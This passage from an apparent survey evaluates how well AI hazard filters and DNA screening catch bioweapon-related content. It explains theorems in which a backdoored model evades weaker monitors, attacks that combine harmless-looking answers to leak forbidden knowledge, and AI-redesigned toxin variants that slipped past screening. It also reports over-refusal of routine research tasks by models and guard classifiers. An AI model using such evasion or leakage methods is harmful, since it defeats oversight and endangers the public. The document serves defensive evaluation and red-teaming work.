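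Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and texts of any length, so, as Glukhov and colleagues concede, it does not strictly apply to real computers. They point out that malware detection has still proved hard in practice. Even where the theorem applies, a filter that releases only the programs it can prove harmless will never release a harmful one, though it will block many harmless ones. Recall of 100% is therefore possible, but not together with a false-positive rate of zero.

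The theorem applies less well to biology and chemistry than to malware, because a program's behaviour follows from its code, whereas the success of a laboratory method depends on facts about cells and molecules that may not be in the text. But a filter doesn't have to determine whether the method works, since an expert can recognise a weapons protocol as dangerous without knowing whether every step would succeed.

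Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate theorem for texts of limited length, which applies to filters that examine only the output. It assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible way the user specifies, and that a rewritten impermissible text is still impermissible if the reader knows how to reverse the rewriting. It also assumes that the filter has no information about which rewritings the reader can reverse. Under these assumptions, P, the set of permissible texts, must contain either every text or none, so the filter has to release everything or block everything. This is because, for any permissible text and any impermissible one, some reversible rewriting turns the impermissible text into the permissible one. Since the reader might be able to reverse it, the filter has to treat the permissible text as impermissible.

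The weak point of this standard is the word "might". It makes a weather forecast hazardous because someone could have a rule that converts it into instructions for a weapon. But to write a rule for that forecast, they would already need the instructions, so they would learn nothing from the forecast. Glukhov and colleagues accept a version of this objection, noting that an attacker usually doesn't know in advance what the model would write, and that a general-purpose rewriting is extremely unlikely to produce one of a small number of approved texts. They also say the theorem does not cover filters that examine the request and the answer together, such as the classifier of Cunningham and colleagues.

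The paper describes a system that could support a claim that outputs contain no hazardous content. The developer writes a limited set of templates, has people check each one, and lets the model only choose among them. If requests are also limited to templates and the model always gives the same answer to the same request, a lookup table could replace the model. The developer could then inspect every possible output, but would lose most of the reasons for using a language model.

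### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter that cannot read a text can still block it for looking odd. The cryptographic results remove this defence, at least for some models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that sit outside the model and use much less computing power than it does. The peer-reviewed version is *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

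In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the filter takes t^ε steps when the model takes t, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If ε = 0.5, a model that takes a trillion steps would have a filter that takes a million.

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody else can solve it without a set amount of computation, however many processors they use. Decades of experience suggest that the standard example has no shortcut, but no one has proved it.

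Let G be a source of innocent prompts that is varied enough to be unpredictable. By the theorem, there is a model M′ and a source G′ of adversarial prompts that can make M′ produce harmful outputs, and no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish the adversarial prompts from those produced by G.

Here, a filter's ability to "distinguish" adversarial prompts from innocent ones means the share of adversarial prompts it flags minus the share of innocent prompts it flags. This difference is Youden's J, and under the theorem it is close to zero. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent prompts would therefore catch only about 0.1% of these adversarial ones.

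The theorem establishes only that M′ exists. This model behaves almost exactly like an ordinary one on innocent prompts, but it has a special mode in which it recovers and follows concealed instructions. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological". They give two reasons to take it seriously. An outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough to defeat the filter. They also note that in 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that had once looked just as artificial. The first reason is a good one for a regulator but weaker for a developer, who can inspect the model and needs a filter for that model alone.

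The existence of M′ doesn't show that every model has such a mode, so the theorem does not support the much broader reading in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), that the result should hold for any filter-based system. The article does report evidence that the weakness matters in practice. Jaiden Fairoze, a researcher at Berkeley, and his collaborators got prompts past the filters of several commercial models with a far simpler method inspired by the theorem, which Fairoze said did not really use any cryptography. Measuring how often such attempts succeed against a given system is a task for red-teaming.

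The size of the gap in computing power also matters. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters and that models like GPT-5 are significantly larger. However, a filter that uses 1% of the model's computing power is too powerful for the theorem to apply. If the model takes a trillion steps, the filter can take ten billion, which is 10,000 times the limit in the example. Time-lock puzzles may well defeat a filter of that size too, but proving it would take a stronger assumption. The theorem therefore does not establish Ball and colleagues' conclusion that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorem is more worrying for systems with a first stage that uses little computing power, such as that of Cunningham and colleagues.

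The limits are stricter if the model helps the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove that when the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter with a cryptographically feasible running time can catch the adversarial prompts, even if it runs longer than the model. This result matters most to someone filtering a model they suspect another party has tampered with.

A further theorem shows that for every model M, there exist another model M′ and a measure of harm H′ such that H′ rates the outputs of M′ as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the outputs of M. The theorem again covers filters that run longer than the model. H′ represents the real-world effects of acting on the text, and computing it can take far more time than any efficient filter has. Ball and colleagues concede that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to judge.

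Specialists can recognise a known method for producing a dangerous biological agent, but they may not recognise a new design whose effects only an experiment would reveal. A classifier trained on their judgements would probably miss such a design too. The miss would not lower the classifier's measured recall, because the same kind of specialist also labels the test data.

### Harm from a combination of answers

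A user can also learn something dangerous from answers that are each acceptable. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues observed that a filter examining one conversation has no access to what the user has collected in others. They concluded that, in the worst case, where the user can give the model any instructions, an output filter prevents leaks only if it permits a single output.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a way to measure the harm. It distinguishes security adversaries, who want the model to produce a specific forbidden output and either succeed or fail, from inferential adversaries, who want to know the answer to a forbidden question and can use any outputs that help. Recall measured on single messages is relevant to security adversaries but can miss the threat from inferential ones entirely.

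To measure what an inferential adversary gains, let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence has grown. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to gains that leave the adversary nearly certain. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the second counts 100 times as much.

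Suppose a forbidden question has four possible answers, and the adversary initially gives the correct one a probability of 25%. One acceptable reply raises this to 50%, which is a leakage of 0.35 with natural logarithms. Three independent replies of the same strength raise it to 90%, a leakage of 1.15. Each reply alone would raise the probability only to 50%, so a filter that judges replies one at a time may have no reason to block any of them.

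Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They chose biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's filter, flagged as unsafe, and used the same filter to screen exchanges between a small adversary model and a larger target model. On the biology questions, adversaries that combined acceptable answers achieved an average leakage of 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a standard jailbreaking method. The differences were smaller in chemistry, and for one model the difference could have been due to chance.

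Each attempt typically involved six exchanges, and when the adversary combined answers, the filter flagged an average of at most 0.34 exchanges per attempt. If experts had labelled each exchange separately and found them all acceptable, none of the leakage would have counted as a miss.

Making a weapon takes much more than answering multiple-choice questions correctly. The 2023 paper also acknowledges that combining answers may require the user to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who already knows this may gain little from the model, although the later experiment suggests that a second model can supply some of this knowledge when the user lacks it. Developers can also judge a whole conversation or an account's history instead of single messages, which would catch some combinations but would not cover what the user has learned elsewhere.

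### The cost of limiting leakage

Glukhov and colleagues also define the guarantee that a defence against an inferential adversary must provide. The developer specifies which adversaries the guarantee covers, based on their prior beliefs, and how many questions, k, they may ask. The defence meets the standard if the expected leakage is at most ε for every such adversary and every choice of k questions. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the running times.) Such a guarantee is a form of exposure bound, and Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence that achieves one, so the theory does not rule out bounds for limited adversaries.

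If the expected leakage from any one answer is at most ε, the expected leakage from k answers is at most k × ε, plus a term for the dependence between the answers. This term is zero if the answers are independent given what the adversary already believes. To keep the expected leakage from 100 such answers below 1, the developer therefore has to keep the expected leakage from each one below 0.01.

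The defence is crude. The system returns the model's real answer with probability ε divided by the highest expected leakage from any single answer, and otherwise returns an empty reply. If the ratio is above 1, it always returns the real answer. The table shows the effect when the developer sets a total limit of 1, the worst single answer has an expected leakage of 0.5, and the answers are independent.

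| Questions allowed | Leakage allowed per answer | Share of real answers returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

The system becomes less useful to honest users in the same proportion. At 100 questions, it would be 2% as useful as before, and few people would use it. A developer could apply the defence only to sensitive questions, but a classifier would have to identify them, so the guarantee would depend on that classifier's recall.

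Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that limits leakage also limits what honest users can learn, though a cleverer defence might limit it less. If a defence keeps leakage per answer below ε, an honest user can learn at most ε plus two further terms from an answer. One term is larger when the honest user's question has less in common with the forbidden ones, and the other is larger when the answer makes an adversary more confident of harmless conclusions. A historian might therefore lose almost nothing, while most of the loss would fall on someone like a vaccine researcher whose questions closely resemble those of a weapons developer.

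The guarantee also depends on the developer's assumptions about the adversary. It fails if the adversary starts with knowledge the developer did not allow for, or asks more than k questions. The developer also has to find the worst case over every possible question, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes harder as the number of possible combinations grows.

### From worst cases to failure rates

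An impossibility theorem concerns the worst inputs that could exist, so it can't determine a filter's miss rate, which depends on the inputs people actually send. Suppose a filter catches 96% of ordinary hazardous prompts and 0.1% of prompts like those in the cryptographic theorem. Overall recall is 95% if the second kind makes up 1% of all hazardous prompts, and 48% if it makes up half. The theorem is compatible with both figures and isn't evidence for one over the other.

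A developer therefore cannot promise that an external filter that uses little computation will catch every hazardous text for any model and any user. The developer can make a narrower promise about one model and users with limited knowledge, computing power and questions, if it states those limits and has evidence that they hold.

A developer who relies on a statistical bound would want a monitor that detects when traffic stops resembling the test data. For a model like M′, no external monitor that uses little compute could do this, because it could not distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones. The developer would need other grounds for trusting the bound, such as controls on who can use the model, inspection of its internal workings, or a record of determined attempts to defeat the filter.

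## Tests of keyword lists and sequence screening

Pattern filters are the easiest hazard filters to test because they match fixed items. A tester can run every item on the list through the filter and count how many it flags. A filter that flags them all has 100% recall against its list, but its recall against all hazardous content also depends on how much of that content the list covers. If the list covers 70% of the hazardous content a system produces, and the filter catches nothing else, its recall against that content is 70%.

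### Full recall against a list

A keyword filter searches a text for listed words. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used one to search biology papers. Their list contains pandemic viruses, controlled pathogens and toxins with their synonyms, and 14 entries for chemicals. It draws on US research policy and on the control list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons.

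A keyword filter with full recall against its list catches every text that contains a listed term. But a text can describe a dangerous method without using any of those terms, and some of the BioTIER prompts don't name an agent. Sharma, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that string matching "inevitably misses" content that has the same meaning in different words. String matching also flags harmless texts, such as a history of anthrax outbreaks.

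In chemistry, the best-known list is the set of three schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The schedules name some chemicals individually and define others as families with a common core structure. Software can check for an individual chemical by its registry number or exact structure, and for a family by searching a molecule for the common core.

A filter with full recall against the schedules flags every scheduled chemical it receives in a form it can read. The treaty covers more than the schedules, since any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose. Chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, is on none of the schedules. The treaty's members agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, a year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. A structure match also identifies only the substance,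 and the same substance may be used in industry or in a weapon.

Companies that make DNA to order screen each sequence before producing it. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, they compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and review any match above a set threshold. They also compare the protein it encodes, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. DNA screening can therefore catch close relatives of a listed item as well as exact copies.

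DNA screening is meant to let a company clear an order with high confidence that it is not dangerous. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) says that screening does this only for known sequences and close variants. Even with full recall against the database, it could miss dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms, heavily modified proteins and entirely new designs. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* adds that people could in theory build harmful constructs without any sequence from a pathogen, while official guidance in the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU still concentrates on listed agents. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that screening by DNA companies also has no effect on someone who has the equipment to turn a design into a protein without them.

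### Screening tools on known sequences

In December 2022, developers still had no shared materials or methods for testing DNA screening tools, according to *Workshop Report* (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later built a test set from the government's screening recommendations and sent it to developers with the labels hidden. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool had a recall above 95% and classified more than 97% of the sequences correctly.

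Most of the disagreements involved a single tool. Laird and colleagues traced them to differences in the tools' methods or in how their developers define a sequence of concern. Some apparent misses may therefore be disputes about the reference label. Because NIST based the test on official recommendations, a high score shows that a tool follows those recommendations, not that it catches hazards they omit.

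Similarity searches can also raise many false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which on average 34% of results wrongly indicated similarity to a sequence of concern. A match is a reason for an expert to review an order, and experts will clear many of these orders.

### AI-redesigned proteins

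A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with different sequences can fold into similar shapes. AI design software can now propose new sequences for a known shape. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that researchers preparing for an October 2023 workshop used AI to produce alternative sequences for the toxin ricin and sent them to four DNA companies. Virtually all of the sequences passed the companies' screening. This early trial suggested that DNA screening could miss such sequences.

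Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger test, reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The team, which included Microsoft researchers and developers of the screening tools, used open-source design software to generate variants of harmful proteins and ran the sequences through four screening tools. They generated roughly 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

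The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, detection of ricin variants fell to zero in some cases. A tool could therefore have almost perfect recall on its list and still miss every sequence in a new group derived from a listed item.

The developers then updated their tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the study's preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports an average detection rate of 97% across the updated tools. Detection rates differed between tools, so the average doesn't show how well the tool a given company uses performs. The developers designed the update to catch this kind of variant, so the figure is weak evidence about other kinds.

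The 97% also covers only the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep the original protein's function. Suppose there are 10,000 such variants, of which only 1,000 would work, and a tool misses 300 of the 10,000. If the missed variants are as likely to work as the others, the tool misses 30 working proteins and its recall on real hazards is 97%. Its recall would be 70% if all 300 worked and 100% if none did. The variants that least resemble the original are the hardest to detect and probably also the least likely to work, so the true figure may well be above 97%, but only laboratory tests could show whether it is.

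In a laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made redesigned versions of harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Versions with a predicted structure similar to the original did not necessarily keep its activity. The researchers concluded that design software was not yet powerful enough to reliably rewrite a given protein so that it stayed active and escaped screening. They also found that checking the designs took a lot of time, skill and money. These results also make the missed variants less alarming, but they come from stand-in proteins and don't establish which variants of the 72 harmful proteins would work.

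### Shorter pieces of DNA

Customers often order short pieces of DNA instead of whole genes, and a short piece gives screening software less to compare. In a 2024 framework, the US government asked for tools that detect hazardous pieces of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) or more, and recommended that they detect pieces as short as 50 by October 2026. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the updated tools at lengths from 200 nucleotides down to 25. They cut the DNA for 5,505 hazardous proteins and redesigned variants into about 700,000 pieces, and the DNA for 1,036 harmless designs into about 170,000.

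A protein counted as detected if a tool flagged at least one of its pieces. Two of the four tools did about as well on pieces down to about 50 nucleotides long as on whole sequences. The third missed more proteins as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better.

The study summarises each tool's performance with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines correct and incorrect decisions in one number:

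MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

True positives (TP) are hazardous items that a tool flags, and false negatives (FN) are hazardous items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it clears. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that is always wrong scores −1. At 50 nucleotides, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

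These scores do not apply to real orders, because MCC depends on the share of sequences that are hazardous. The test set had about five hazardous proteins for every harmless one. According to Science News, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience said at a news briefing that a flag for a concerning protein is "an incredibly rare thing" in practice. A tool with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have an MCC of 0.83 on the test set, but about 0.04 if one order in 10,000 were hazardous.

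Wittmann and colleagues used only variants that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the earlier study. The test therefore measures how well detection carries over to shorter pieces, and it largely excludes the variants that the tools are most likely to miss at any length.

Detection fell as the pieces became less similar to the original. Wittmann and colleagues believe that current design software largely cannot produce proteins different enough to make the tools useless, but they expect the tools to become less effective as that software improves. They recommend developing screening that predicts what a sequence does, but say no such system is ready for operational use.

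Abel and colleagues explain how screening by function could start. Predicting everything a protein might do is extremely hard, but a company only needs to know whether it can confidently exclude certain harmful functions. A small model could be trained to check for one type of toxin, for example, and refer any uncertain case to an expert. This would still be screening against a list, but of functions instead of sequences, and full recall on that list would not cover harmful functions that nobody had listed.

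### A keyword search of 52,000 preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues combined a keyword filter with a language model to look for dual-use research. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. The keyword filter selected 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then assessed the 1,000 most recent of these, about 2% of all the papers collected.

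GPT-4.1 scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine cover types of dual-use research, three cover pathogens with pandemic potential, and five cover practical details such as production methods. The researchers ran the scoring three times and flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3. They flagged 232 papers, or 23.2%. Of these, 114 met a dual-use criterion, 142 met a pandemic criterion, and 53 met a criterion for practical detail. Some papers were in more than one group.

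A flag in this study mostly indicates a paper's subject. A paper can score a 3 on clear contextual evidence alone, even if its abstract reports no dangerous result, and research on any pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people meets one criterion. When the researchers applied the method to a study of how a bat coronavirus infects cells, it flagged the study on three criteria, although they regard the work as legitimate public health research. They do not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous, and they say the scores are not definitive judgements of risk. They assessed only titles and abstracts, which usually leave out the detailed methods.

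To check the scoring, the researchers applied it to 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keywords had not selected and 500 random papers from a server outside biology. Across all criteria, the bioRxiv papers averaged 0.020 and the non-biology papers 0.001, compared with 1.162 for the selected papers, so the scoring does respond to subject matter. However, a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the selected papers an average of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average. The number of flagged papers therefore depends heavily on which model does the scoring.

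The comparison also does not rule out many misses by the keyword filter. Even if none of the 500 unselected bioRxiv papers deserved a flag, by the rule of three up to about 0.6% of all 50,352 unselected papers, or about 300, could deserve one. If GPT-4.1 flagged the same share of all 2,361 selected papers as it did of the newest 1,000, it would flag about 550. The keyword filter's recall could then be as low as 65%, even with GPT-4.1's judgements as the reference labels.

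Those judgements were not very stable. The researchers measured agreement between repeated runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4.1 did not reach 0.80, the usual minimum for reliable conclusions, on any of the 17 criteria. Agreement was weakest on routes for making or acquiring an agent (0.33) and on details relevant to weaponisation (0.40), the criteria most relevant to an assessor of hazardous content. Higher agreement would not have proved the scores right, because a model can make the same mistake in all three runs. The study lacks expert labels on any large scale, so nobody can calculate the precision or recall of its flags.

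### Filtering the training data

Developers can also filter a model's training data to try to keep it from acquiring hazardous knowledge, though the evidence that this works is mixed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering language models' training data made it harder to restore hazardous knowledge through further training. Sharma, Singh and colleagues cite that work and note that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

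OpenAI saw less effect in its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify. The company had reduced the share of biology in the model's training data, and expected the model to do worse on biology tests than o4-mini, which has similar general ability but did not have the same reduction. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss's biology results were "not off trend".

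Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers removed viruses that infect humans and similar organisms from the training data, and they found that the model performed poorly on proteins from human viruses, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether that weakness would last. The paper introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how well a model predicts viral genome sequences, the effects of mutations and a virus's ability to cause disease.

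Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that less than an hour of further training on one graphics processor brought the model's predictions for the kind of virus its developers had removed from the training data to about the level it achieved on harmless sequences from its original training. Even without further training, the model's internal states contained enough information to predict the effects of mutations about as well as ESM2-650M, a model trained on unfiltered data.

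The recovered ability was weak. The predicted effects of mutations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the measured effects, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse, and their data on disease covered only influenza A. ESM2-650M is also less than a tenth of the size of the Evo 2 version they tested, so matching it does not show that filtering had no effect. But the results do undermine the inference that a model trained on clean data is incapable. A data filter with full recall would show that the training data did not contain the listed viruses, but a model can still learn about them from related material that the filter correctly left in.

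## Tests of learned classifiers on labelled examples

Unlike a pattern filter, a learned classifier has no list of what it should catch. To measure its recall, testers have to collect examples, decide which are hazardous and count how many of those it flags. The result depends on the examples as much as on the classifier, but developers usually publish much less about the examples than about the classifier.

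### From taxonomy to score

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a good example because it reports recall figures and outlines how OpenAI obtained them. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but added safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI began by dividing biological content into three categories. Weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers content that would meaningfully help someone design, grow or deploy an agent that can replicate, even if the purpose is a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work. The filter should block the first two categories and allow the third. Toxins and chemicals don't replicate, so the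 high-risk category, as published, leaves them out.

The filter has two stages. A fast topic classifier checks whether content is about biology and, if so, passes it to a reasoning monitor, a language model that works through each case. The monitor decides which category the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

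OpenAI tested the two stages on different examples. For the topic classifier, it used prompts and answers that resembled real traffic. Their labels were synthetic, which usually means that a model assigned them. For the monitor, it chose hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and content on the border between high and low risk. Biology experts labelled these by hand and calibrated their judgements against one another.

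OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold so that recall was at least 0.95 and accepted the resulting false alarms, whereas Cunningham and colleagues limited false alarms first.

| Stage | What it separates | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from other subjects | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and high-risk dual use from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

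F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but OpenAI says it deliberately favoured recall, so F1 is a poor measure of whether the filter did what OpenAI wanted.

The topic classifier's precision tells readers something about real use, because its test resembled real traffic. About a quarter of what it sent to the monitor was not biology. The monitor's precision can't be read that way, since OpenAI chose the mix of examples. It doesn't reveal the false-positive rate either, which is

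false-positive rate = recall × [(1 − precision) / precision] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)].

OpenAI did not publish what share of the monitor's test examples were hazardous. The monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the acceptable examples if half of the test set was hazardous, or about 5% if a tenth was.

The number of examples was also not published, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the recall. With 100 hazardous examples, a measured recall of 0.838 would be compatible with a true recall between about 75% and 90%. With 1,000, the range would be about 81% to 86%.

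OpenAI lists the reliability of both stages as above 99.9%, which is presumably the share of the time that they were running. A filter misses everything while it is down. Being down 0.1% of the time hardly matters when the miss rate is already 16%, but it would double the misses of a filter meant to miss one item in 1,000.

### Why 80% is only an illustration

The system blocks a hazardous answer only if both stages flag it. Multiplying the two stages' recalls gives 0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.80, but this may not be the recall of the whole system. If it were, about one hazardous answer in five would have got past the filter.

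The 96% figure is the share of all biology content that the topic classifier recognised. Hardly any of that content is hazardous, so the figure is not a recall for hazardous content. The classifier probably catches more than 96% of openly worded requests for laboratory instructions, because they are easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about a houseplant. It may catch far fewer requests when someone has tried to hide the subject. The product of the two stages' recall would be 84% if the topic classifier recognised 99.9% of hazardous answers, and 59% if it recognised 70%.

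The second number comes from cases that OpenAI picked for being difficult, some of them because the previous monitor had failed on them. The monitor would probably do better on ordinary hazardous requests. If its recall on those were 97%, with 99.9% at the first stage, the whole filter would catch almost 97% of them.

Multiplying the two recalls also assumes that the two stages fail independently, but that matters much less here than the choice of examples. If both recalls were measured on the same set of hazardous examples, the combined recall would lie between 0.798 and 0.838, however closely the failures were related. The choice of examples could change it by tens of percentage points.

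The model itself declines many hazardous requests, so even a sound figure for the filter would not give the share that succeed. OpenAI tested the model without its filters on prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and 87.9% of its responses were safe. On a hard sample resembling real traffic, 96.9% were safe. Multiplying the 12.1% of responses that were unsafe by the filter's supposed 20% miss rate gives 2.4%, but this calculation combines results from three different sets of examples.

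OpenAI acknowledges that disallowed information could briefly appear in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in its record of actions, even when the system blocks the final answer. It considers the risk limited because such text is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. A test that scores only final answers would count these cases as successful blocks.

### How the choice of examples changes the score

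Testers can get very different scores from the same system by changing what they ask it. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes tests by SecureBio in which the model rarely or never refused questions from standard biology benchmarks. With the same safeguards in place, it refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tasks and agent tasks. Neither result predicts how often the model would refuse real users, who ask a different mix of questions.

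The difficulty of a test alone can change a score substantially. ChatGPT agent had a perfect score on OpenAI's older test of requests for help with non-violent crime, but 82.6% of its responses were safe on a newer set of longer conversations on the same subject. OpenAI made the newer set harder because near-perfect scores on the old one no longer showed whether a model had improved.

Since then, OpenAI has reported how safely its models respond to biological prompts, again excluding the filters. The prompts come from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use. OpenAI gives scores for models up to GPT-5.6 Sol in that model family's card and adds GPT-6 Astra in the September 2026 card.

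| Share of responses | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, severe prompts | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe, dual-use prompts | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Not wrongly refused, benign prompts | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the same in both cards, so OpenAI probably used the same prompts. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the models became far less likely to refuse benign requests and slightly more likely to give unsafe help. Astra gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of severe prompts, down from 5.7%, but wrongly refused a few more requests. OpenAI can also give Astra a stricter boundary for high-risk settings, which covers more dual-use requests. Astra scored 97.7% for safety at that boundary.

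Only 10.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were safe on another set of severe biological prompts. OpenAI had used attacking models to write these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to score low. If one severe request in ten resembled these prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary set, about 86% of Sol's responses would be safe. If half did, the figure would be 52%.

Astra scored 98.2% on the attacking prompts. Some of its lead over Sol comes from how OpenAI built the set, since prompts tuned to defeat an older model may not work on a newer one. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data, to check whether Astra had only learned to resist the attackers used in its training.

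OpenAI tests the filter around Astra, which it calls the misuse monitor, on a separate mixture of borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that has not yet appeared in use. Subject experts and employees validated the examples. The synthetic ones let OpenAI test for rare hazards, but they also mean that OpenAI chooses the proportions in the test. Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well in these tests as the one for GPT-5.5.

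OpenAI says the same of the monitor for GPT-5.6, which has the same basic design and was tested on the same kinds of examples. It reports that the monitor's recall in biology was 94.8% overall, 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers. OpenAI gives no precision or false-positive rate with these figures, so they don't show how much harmless work the monitor blocked to achieve this recall.

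If "overall" means that the system flagged the prompt, the answer or both, these three figures also show how far the failures overlap. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss 12.3% × 10.3%, or 1.3%, of cases. The system missed 5.2%, about four times as many. Using both checks gives higher recall than using either alone, but many of the prompts that the filter misses seem to lead to answers that it also misses.

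The 80% figure for ChatGPT agent is the product of recalls from two sets, while the 94.8% figure comes from testing the whole system on a third, so comparing them doesn't show that the filter now misses a quarter as much. OpenAI also reports an early recall of 93.5% for GPT-5.6's safeguards on key prompts from red-teamers attempting six stand-in tasks for entirely new biological threats. This result is encouraging because the tasks go beyond the known agents the main threat model focuses on, but it covers only the prompts that someone judged to be key.

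### Right flags for the wrong reasons

All the scores so far come from private examples, and most come from the system's developer. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the biology software company LatchBio, describes an outside test of six guard models, which are learned classifiers that anyone can download and place in front of a language model. The test used 33 threat tasks and 40 routine research tasks from LatchBio's own benchmark, BiosecBench-Refusal.

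In earlier work with that benchmark, LatchBio found that the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine questions more often than they refused the threats. It could not tell whether a classifier or some other safeguard had caused a given refusal. LatchBio could test the classifier alone with guard models.

LatchBio put each task's data, such as a genetic sequence or a table, directly into the text. Each guard classified each task three times, and LatchBio used the majority result. Two of the guards, Mistral's Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a written policy, so LatchBio gave them one on biosecurity. The other four used their built-in categories.

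| Guard model | Threat tasks flagged | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

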